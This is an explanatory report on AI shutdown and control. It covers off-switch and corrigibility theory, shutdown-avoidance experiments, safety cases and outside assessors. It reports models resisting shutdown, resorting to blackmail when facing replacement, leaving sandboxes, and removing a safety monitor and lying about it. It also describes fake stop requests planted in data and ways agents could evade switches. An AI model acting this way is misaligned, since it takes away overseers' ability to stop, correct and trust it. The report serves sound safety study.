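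A switch can do harm if it fires at the wrong time. Someone who steals the authority to use it can halt a company's work without breaking into anything else. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that triggering a stop too aggressively, or without clear standards, could cause economic harm. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, is a disputed case. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators criticised the administration's approach as ad hoc and unpredictable, and argued that it gave customers a reason to switch to Chinese open-weight models.

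A broad stop may also turn off the defences. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, and AI News reports that OpenAI's internal monitor ran on GPT-5.4. An order to halt every use of a model family would halt any monitor built on it. Hugging Face had a smaller version of this problem when its investigators tried to use commercial models to study the July attack. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish people analysing an attack from people preparing one. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

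Protecting against a mistaken stop tends to make a necessary one less reliable. Safety engineers manage this with voting among several controllers, each of which can call for a stop. Suppose each controller fails to respond to one real emergency in 100, and calls for a stop without cause on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule for stopping | Emergencies in which the stop fails | Days with a mistaken stop |
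|---|---|---|
| Either of two controllers is enough | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Both of two must agree | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two of three must agree | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 330,000 |

Requiring two of three controllers to agree is a good compromise for halting a cluster or a large training run, where a mistaken halt is expensive. One controller should be enough to freeze a single session, because a mistaken freeze does little harm.

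## Would an AI system let itself be shut down?

An AI system is much easier to shut down if it doesn't resist. Theorists began arguing in the 2000s that a capable agent would have a reason to resist, almost regardless of its task. Since 2025, researchers have tested this idea on actual AI models.

### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

An agent that is off can do nothing more towards its goal, so staying on is useful for almost any goal it could have. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom generalized it in 2012. It doesn't assume that machines fear death. Bostrom called subgoals such as staying on convergent, because agents with very different final goals would all benefit from them.

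Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks the argument into three steps:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent has a better chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running.
2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to try to keep running.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

Staying on is clearly useful while a task is unfinished, but as Thorstad points out, an agent can have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. For example, a coding agent may be meant both to fix a bug and to obey its user. If it keeps working after the user tells it to stop, it makes progress on the bug but disobeys the user. Nobody can use the argument to predict what the agent will do without specifying how much weight each goal has.

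The step from "useful" to "likely to try" also assumes that the agent pursues whatever serves its goals. Critics object that a trained language model need not be a goal-maximiser and may be closer to a large collection of habits, some copied from human writing. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models were trained on short replies that defended the model's continued operation, for instance by pointing to unfinished work. Some of these models then argued against shutdown in longer conversations too. Imitation explains this better than calculation about goals does. The result suggests that developers could train the opposite habit, but a copied habit of resisting shutdown would be no safer than a reasoned one.

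The argument can also rest on a weaker assumption. Reinforcement learning rewards models for finishing tasks, so it favours models that get round obstacles, and an order to stop is an obstacle. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got round obstacles by leaving their sandboxes when they got stuck, although nobody was trying to shut them down. A model that reliably gets round obstacles would have a reason to avoid shutdown during a task, even if it had no lasting goals of its own.

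Thorstad mainly disputes the stronger claim that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster. Such a disaster would badly set back many of the goals an agent might have, so the argument for this claim needs further assumptions. Developers have to worry about much less extreme cases. An agent inside another company's network that ignores a stop order for ten minutes may already have done the harm that the order was meant to prevent.

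### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In their model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. When considering an action, it can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human decide whether to press the switch.

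Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth, on average,

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2,

and switching off is worth 0. A human who never errs would allow the action if it was good and press the switch if it was bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does best to defer because the human's choice tells it something it didn't know.

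Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability e. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e,

which is better than switching off as long as e is below about 0.43. If the robot is more confident and puts the probabilities at 0.95 and 0.05, acting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring 9.5 − 10.5e. It then defers only if e is below about 0.095. Britain's safety regulator assumes that plant operators take the wrong action about one time in ten, which is already too often for this robot.

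| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Error rate below which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | None: any chance of error is too much |

The more confident the robot is, the less human error it takes to make bypassing the switch look worthwhile, whether or not that confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent uncertainty accurately. Making the robot as unsure as possible would leave it of little use, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose between. They also argue that a robot shouldn't always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

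Later papers question the model's assumptions, including the assumption that the robot has a correct picture of what the human might value and only has to learn some details. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gave the robot a 10% chance of a programming error in that picture. In half of those cases, the robot ignored the order to shut down and the human lost 50 points. The average loss from the error was 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the human could gain at best. When Carey hard-coded the robot to obey the order, the human could again gain on average. But this protection failed if the robot could avoid situations where the order would take effect.

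*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that deferring would teach it what people really prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves note that a robot with other ways to learn people's preferences might disable the switch first and learn them later.

An agent may also know things that the human doesn't. Suppose it has checked a program and knows that running it is worth 10, but a human who can't see the check would sensibly switch the agent off. The agent would then lose that 10 by deferring to the human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even an agent helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown for this kind of reason. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the agent defer less. This is a serious problem for developers, because an agent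 that has read thousands of files will usually know more about its task than the person supervising it.

### What a corrigible agent would have to do

The off-switch game makes deference depend on what the agent believes. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wanted an agent that would accept correction even if its programmers had given it the wrong goal. They call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

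- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents it builds.

They then tried to write a scoring rule that would make an agent behave correctly with a single shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and otherwise do its job. The difficulty is deciding how many points to give it for shutting down.

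Suppose an agent expects 100 points from finishing its work, and there is a 50% chance that people will press the button. For a cost of 10 points, the agent can either block the button or provoke somebody into pressing it. These invented numbers give the following expected scores:

| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | **70** | 90 | 30 |
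| 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 150 | 125 | 90 | 140 |

If being shut down is worth 40 points to the agent, its best option is to block the button, but at 150 points it does better by getting someone to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. It leaves the button alone only when shutting down and continuing to run are worth about the same to it.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed making an agent indifferent in this way. Nobody can set the reward by hand, because the amount the agent expects from its work changes as it learns. A LessWrong article, also called *Utility indifference*, gives a formula that works out the compensation automatically:

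compensation = (best expected score from working) − (best expected score from shutting down).

In the first row of the table, the compensation would be 100 − 40 = 60 points. But the article reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found a flaw in this version. The formula subtracts the score for shutting down, and subtracting a score can reward an agent for making that score worse.

Indifference is also fragile. Carey observes that an agent might find another use for the parts or computing power that make up the button. If that use were worth one point, dismantling the button would score 101, compared with 100 for leaving it alone. An indifferent agent also has no reason to build a button into the new agents it creates, so it doesn't meet the fourth condition above.

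Soares and colleagues also rejected adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because a penalty gives the agent a reason to look for methods that it doesn't cover. They wanted a design in which the agent never has an incentive to do either, and reported that nobody yet had one.

### Thornley's theorems and later answers

Soares and colleagues had assumed an agent that maximises a numerical score. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, shows that the difficulty affects a wider class of agents. He proves three theorems, which under certain conditions have these consequences:

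- An agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
- An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- An agent patient enough to be useful will pay a cost now to influence whether somebody presses the button later.

A more patient agent has more reason to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose people will certainly press the shutdown button unless the agent gives up some points now to prevent it, and the agent expects to gain 100 points in ten steps' time if it is still running. If it values points 10% less for each step of delay, it would give up as many as about 35 points now to stay on (100 × 0.9^10). If it values them only 1% less per step, it would give up about 90. Developers want agents that can carry out long projects, which requires the same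 patience that makes agents harder to shut down.

Thorstad replies that the theorems leave out the request itself. His dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it finds, but drops them when he tells it to. Likewise, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once asked, because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm. This is a fair reason not to treat resistance as inevitable. But the agent has to believe the evidence and care about the harm, and people most need a shutdown button when they can't count on either.

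Thornley intended the theorems as a guide to solutions, since a safe agent has to break at least one of their conditions. One proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would do its job well for however long it had, without trying to change that time. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained such agents in simple grid games, where they collect coins and can press a button that delays the end of the game. A fully trained agent picks at random between the short game and the long one, then collects as many coins as possible in the time it has.

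Thorstad objects that this makes agents much less useful. If the short game offered one coin and the long one 100, an ordinary agent would collect 100 and the trained one about 50 on average. He notes that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The loss would matter most when the agent has good reasons to keep working. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explores a related requirement, that an agent's preferences about its task and about the shutdown instruction be independent of each other.

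Goldstein and Robinson (2024) take the opposite approach in *Shutdown-seeking AI* and propose agents whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent learned how to escape human control, it would shut itself down, which would also warn its developers of a dangerous ability. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent could manipulate people into shutting it down, as in the last row of the table above. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than it looks.

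### The experiments of 2025

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would let a shutdown interrupt an assigned task. According to Thorstad, it gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of attempts. When Palisade added an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when Palisade specified in the prompt that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

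Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, investigated the reason with colleagues at Google DeepMind. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each version of the instructions:

| What the model was told | Share of attempts in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| That it might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
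| That shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

These figures count any delay as a failure, so they aren't directly comparable with Palisade's. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does. The model had two conflicting orders and no clear indication of which took priority. In a third of the failures under the original instructions, its reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 attempts each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that the wording would work everywhere, and even 1,000 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

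A critic replying to the post argued that the result fits the self-preservation argument. Shutdown would have prevented the model from finishing its task, so it avoided shutdown until a stronger instruction outweighed the task. One of the DeepMind researchers accepted that shutdown can conflict with an assigned task, but saw no evidence of a general tendency to avoid shutdown across tasks. The two disagreed mainly about the remedy. The researcher thought a standing instruction to put human control first could solve much of the problem, while the critic expected more training on long tasks to make such instructions less reliable.

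Anthropic tested whether models would act against a simulated company that planned to replace them. According to passages of its report reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to do serious harm, including blackmail. A passage quoted in the discussion of the DeepMind post says that most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and were told the replacement shared the company's priorities, so an unfinished task can't explain that result. But some models distrusted the description of their replacement or reasoned badly about what was good for the company, and Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from self-preservation. At the time, it knew of no real case of such behaviour.

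*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) points out that choosing to stay on in a test doesn't demonstrate a motive or intention to survive. To someone trying to stop an agent, the motive matters less than whether the agent stops, but it affects which remedy is likely to work. Clearer instructions can resolve a conflict between two orders but may do little about a goal the model acquired in training.

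### Current models

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published *ShutdownMod*, a larger test of seven recent models. They took records of agents partway through programming tasks, inserted a request to stop and recorded the reply. The requests included a direct order, a notice that the task was cancelled and a warning about costs. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 trials, models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

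The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers hid a fake stop request in a file or other data that the agent read.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
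| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some of what looks like resistance is therefore reasonable caution. An outsider can stop an agent that obeys any text telling it to stop, as the results for Gemini show. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests, but without a signature check it also ignored almost a quarter of the real ones. With the check, it complied with every real request on these tasks.

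A model may keep working even after it verifies the signature on a request to stop. In a set of sessions recorded from real developers' work, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Models often explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a cost warning that told it to stop as a reason to work faster. Without the signature check, 77% of the failures were silent. The agent carried on without explicitly refusing, so staff who watched only for refusals would have missed these failures.

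These rates are far lower than Palisade's, but they don't show that models have become more obedient, because the tests differ so much. Biyani and colleagues also measured only how models replied to a request, and blocked any commands the models issued. An agent that talked its operator out of sending the request would have scored as fully compliant. The tests also could not reveal resistance based on goals acquired in training.

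The sessions from real developers are the most informative about ordinary use. Two other AI models rated how likely each transcript was to be a test. They gave these sessions an average score of 0.79 out of 1, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts of real use, and scored the two standard benchmarks at 0.95 or more.

### Keeping the switch out of the model's reach

Even with the best of these results, a message to the model would not be a reliable kill switch. If staff send a stop request to 1,000 agents and 0.3% don't comply, three agents keep working. At Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench 2, 117 agents would keep working. Staff therefore need a way to stop agents through the harness, the machine or the network that works the same way whatever the model does.

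The request can still be useful as a first step. For a routine stop, staff could send a signed request, give the agent 30 seconds to save its work, and then cut it off whether or not it has replied. If they suspect the agent is attacking something, they should skip the request, because a warning gives it time to react. Developers can also reduce the conflict between finishing a task and stopping by telling agents beforehand that a stop order outranks any task and that nobody will count unfinished work against them.

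In Carey's games, a hard-coded shutdown order worked until the robot found a way around the situation in which the order applied. A real agent could similarly evade an external switch by starting a program on a machine that the switch doesn't cover. It could also influence the people who decide whether to shut it down. Thornley lists promises and threats among the ways an advanced agent might prevent a shutdown. Staff should therefore be able to order a shutdown based on evidence from independent monitors, without first having to persuade the agent.

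Shutdown drills should use a harmless agent instructed to ignore stop requests. Most agents comply with most requests, so a drill with an ordinary agent may succeed without testing the external switch.

Even with an external switch, a system's willingness to be shut down still matters. Soares and colleagues warned that sufficiently capable systems may be very difficult to correct unless they cooperate, and a system that is better at hacking can reach more of the equipment around it. A developer can rely on the switch alone only while it is confident that the system can't reach the switch.

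## How can these measures keep up with fast capability growth?

A developer tests its sandbox, monitors and kill switch against the models it has. Within months it has a more capable model, which may need safeguards that don't exist yet. Red lines can keep up only if developers notice when a model crosses one and respond before the model becomes dangerous.

### How far below the danger a line must be

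Suppose a company draws a line at some level of ability and starts preparing safeguards once a model crosses it. A model may cross the line the day after a test, so staff may not find out until the next one. They then have to interpret the results, and engineers have to build the safeguards. The company's models keep improving in the meantime. If their ability doubles every d months, then over the whole delay it grows by a factor of

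2^((time between tests + time to interpret + time to prepare) ÷ d).

If the company tests every three months, interprets the results immediately and needs two months to prepare safeguards, the delay is five months. In that time, an ability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 2.4 (2^(5/4)), and one that doubles every 89 days grows by a factor of about 3.3.

The line has to be below the danger point by at least that factor. If models become dangerous when they can complete tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours, the line can be no higher than about 42 hours at the slower rate of growth and about 31 hours at the faster one. If tests might also understate a model's ability by half, both limits have to be halved.

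| Delay | Growth if ability doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months, two months to prepare | 2.4 times | 3.3 times |
| The same, plus a month to interpret the results | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| Tests every two weeks, two months to prepare | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Tests every two weeks, one week to switch on finished safeguards | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
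| Two years to prepare, whatever the tests | 64 times | About 300 times |

The last row is plausible, since Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. In the example above, a company that started preparing only after a model crossed its line would need to set that line at about an hour and a half. Even on METR's lowest estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol was far past that level in June 2026.

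A margin that was wide enough also becomes too narrow if growth speeds up. The line at 42 hours leaves five months at the slower rate but about 111 days at the faster one, so the safeguards would be ready six weeks late.

All of this assumes that ability grows smoothly. A new training method or better tools can raise it suddenly, taking a model from just below the line to beyond the danger point with no test in between. A wider margin protects against larger jumps, but nobody knows how large a jump can be. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in training compute. The assessment adds that another change in risk could conceivably take a threefold increase or less. In a 100-day training run at constant speed, compute triples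 between day 33 and the end. A developer that tested only in the first month and after the run would find an ability that emerged over that period missing in the first test and complete in the second.

### Where the doubling times come from

Both rates come from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. AISI later calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months using METR's stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a doubling "roughly every four months".

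None of these reliably shows how fast danger is growing. METR said in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks, which makes the recent trend hard to read. Most of the tasks are also in software. A model that handles programming tasks twice as long may be barely more useful to someone trying to grow a virus, or it may have just gained the one skill that an attacker lacked. A developer can use the doubling times to plan how often to test, but needs separate evidence for each kind of harm to decide how wide the margin should be.

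### Ways to gain time

Testing during training lets developers find dangerous capabilities sooner. They can test a checkpoint every two weeks, or try a method on a small scale first. In August 2026, OpenAI used smaller runs to study model behaviour and check its safeguards while its largest reinforcement learning run was on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Small runs can't reveal an ability that appears only at full scale, so developers still need to test the large run.

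Frequent tests do little good if the safeguards take years to build, so a developer can start preparing when a forecast indicates that a crossing is near. Suppose its models can handle 10-hour tasks and the danger point is 40 hours, two doublings away. That leaves eight months at the slower rate and just under six at the faster one. A seven-month project would finish more than a month late at the faster rate, so a cautious developer plans for that rate.

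Clymer and colleagues extended METR's trend in 2025 and found that agents might complete week-long software tasks by early 2027, but cautioned that trends in short tasks may not hold for long ones. Pachocki's forecast of unspecified new abilities at lower perplexity is less useful for planning. It could justify tighter isolation for any model that reaches that level, but engineers can't build a filter against a danger nobody has identified.

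Some safeguards are useful whatever the danger, and developers can build them before any red line requires them. Anthropic used part of its six-week pretraining delay to do this. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. Before using a significant algorithmic advance in training, the company also assesses whether the advance is safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting model. At the two rates above, ability grows by about 27% or 39% in six weeks, so the delay adds a little to the margin, and the security work may well matter more.

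### Reversing the default with safety cases

Under a capability threshold, training continues unless a result stops it. Requiring a safety case reverses this default. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, so the developer has to wait if the evidence is unclear. Operators in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

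A training run is on hold while reviewers examine the case for it, so a slow review doesn't give the model time to improve. But the model still improves between reviews, so a case approved at the start of a run has to remain valid for the model at the end of it.

Suppose a developer wants to show that agents in a training run will not reach the internet and stay there. It estimates a 5% chance that they get out of the sandbox during the run, a 10% chance that monitors miss an escape, and a 1% chance that the run fails to stop after an alarm. If these are independent, the probability of an escape that nobody stops is

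0.05 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.5%, or about one in 180.

All these figures are invented. The 5% chance of escape would be estimated from earlier models' attacks on the sandbox. If training improves the new model's hacking enough to raise that chance to 50%, the result becomes about one in 18, even though the written argument is unchanged. A safety case therefore needs an expiry condition, such as a score on a hacking test at which the developer must stop and write a new case.

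OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to reinforcement learning. The company wants structured safety documentation to be a requirement before any frontier RL run continues. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes a case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
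2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
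5. If a new finding might invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the company puts into action a plan to pause every affected run.

The guidelines also describe the evidence a case should contain, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several examples. AI agents and people should check the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating. Developers should track how often a model recognises a test, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide the rest. Developers should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

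Individual vetoes let one doubtful reviewer stop a run. If each of three reviewers had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time, but a majority would only half the time. They are unlikely to be fully independent, though, since they work for the same company and read the same document. OpenAI tries to counter the pressure to proceed by holding the leader of a run responsible for its safety case in performance reviews. It also wants auditors to have enough access to verify the argument.

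OpenAI has since connected safety cases to a switch called Control Room, announced in November, which can stop a research job from getting further output from a model. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job involving agents must have a link to an approved safety case. Control Room gives each job an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If staff or monitors order a stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests. Because stop orders take effect quickly, most of the remaining delay is in detecting the problem and deciding what to do.

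The September guidelines cover only RL training. The reviews that OpenAI requires before internal deployment and public release need a different safety argument. During research, OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring because it can't yet be confident in how the model behaves. In internal deployment, employees can give the model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, company code and infrastructure, according to IT之家. OpenAI then relies more on the model's good behaviour, system-level controls and live monitoring. Showing that a model won't misuse its access is harder than showing that it has none, so the later reviews need better evidence. Mistakes at those stages also have more serious consequences.

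The main objection to safety cases is that nobody yet knows how to make one rigorous for a frontier model. OpenAI accepts this, calling them an "aspirational north star", and expects matching aviation or nuclear power to be difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. An aircraft maker can draw on long experience with similar parts, while the reviewers of a training run have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues) argues for the method on behalf of AISI but lists open research questions about how to do it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent and sets out to rethink the method's foundations.

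A weak case could do harm by making a guess look like proof. Reviewers may also let standards slip when delays are expensive. But a company that writes no case relies on the same assumptions without writing them down, so nobody can challenge them. Mowshowitz took roughly this view of OpenAI's guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He doubted whether they would be enough, but thought they would be a very large improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out.

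### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Outsiders can check a case only if they can see the evidence. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models and safeguards during training and internal use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

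| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
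| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to testing a safety case. Six of its researchers will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal any attempt. A safety case that relied on any of these claims would fail if that claim were false.

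Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest candidates. Apollo can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

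In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Mowshowitz argues that the pilots fall far short of that because they are brief, give no access to Slack and don't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge and say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why OpenAI was negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more.

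OpenAI says it has to balance deep access for outside assessors with security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no standard terms for such work yet. Companies fear that assessors might take their secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo calls its pilot a first step towards broader access. The terms have improved in at least one respect, because Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. METR and Redwood Research, which each placed one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from their public summary.

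The critics' strongest point is that an assessor who can examine only agreed claims may miss problems the company failed to anticipate, and finding those is a large part of the reason for inviting outsiders. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities within the chosen run. The speed of development also limits what a fixed-term assessment can contribute. Four months is about one doubling at the slower of the two rates, so by the time Apollo finishes, OpenAI may have moved on to a much more capable model. Continuous access would suit fast development better, as Altman's pledge implied.

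### When AI does the AI research

A red line on automated AI research is the hardest to keep up with, because crossing it can help models reach every other line sooner. In November 2026, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. If AI doubled the pace again, a doubling time of four months would become two, and a company with a five-month delay would need a margin of 5.7 times instead of 2.4. The company would have to lower its red lines while its models were approaching them faster.

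AI can also weaken a company's safeguards from the inside. Clymer and colleagues describe how agents could falsify safety experiments, plant dangerous knowledge in training data or use computing power meant for experiments to do unmonitored research. Some behaviour of this kind has already appeared. UA.News reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors from users. In October, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A developer that lets such agents help write its safety case needs people who can check the result, even though these incidents don't show a plan to sabotage safety work.

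The Beijing statement permits AI to improve itself only with explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. A manager who approves a thousand changes she can't follow has arguably complied with the wording. The researchers held a two-day workshop, where 20 participants arrived at two thresholds and four minimum safeguards.

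- **AI agents automate most internal research and engineering.** A developer reaches this threshold when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its software research than by dismissing half of its engineers and researchers. By then, people at the company should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, and the company should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power.
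- **AI agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities.** With help from only a handful of people, and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, agents could quickly reach abilities sufficient to kill tens of millions. "Quickly" means within about a year. By then, the developer should rapidly tell its government about new catastrophic risks, including those from models in internal use. It should also have security strong enough to stop both well-funded attackers and its own AI systems from stealing its software.

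Clymer and colleagues offer the thresholds as communication tools and don't intend them to trigger action automatically. They are unsure whether rapid self-improvement of the second kind will ever happen. But they want the safeguards in place before a developer reaches each threshold, which makes sense given how long preparation takes.

Developers have published their own measurements of automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people supervised that work and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.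 It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These measurements don't directly show whether a company has reached Clymer and colleagues' first threshold, because a model can write most of the code while people make the important decisions. METR's finding is more informative. If AI nearly doubles the pace at Anthropic, giving it up would cut the pace almost in half. Dismissing half the researchers would probably reduce it by no more than that, because the rest would still have all the computing power. By this rough comparison, Anthropic is at or near the threshold. The comparison isn't exact, since the pace at which models improve is not the same as productivity in software research.

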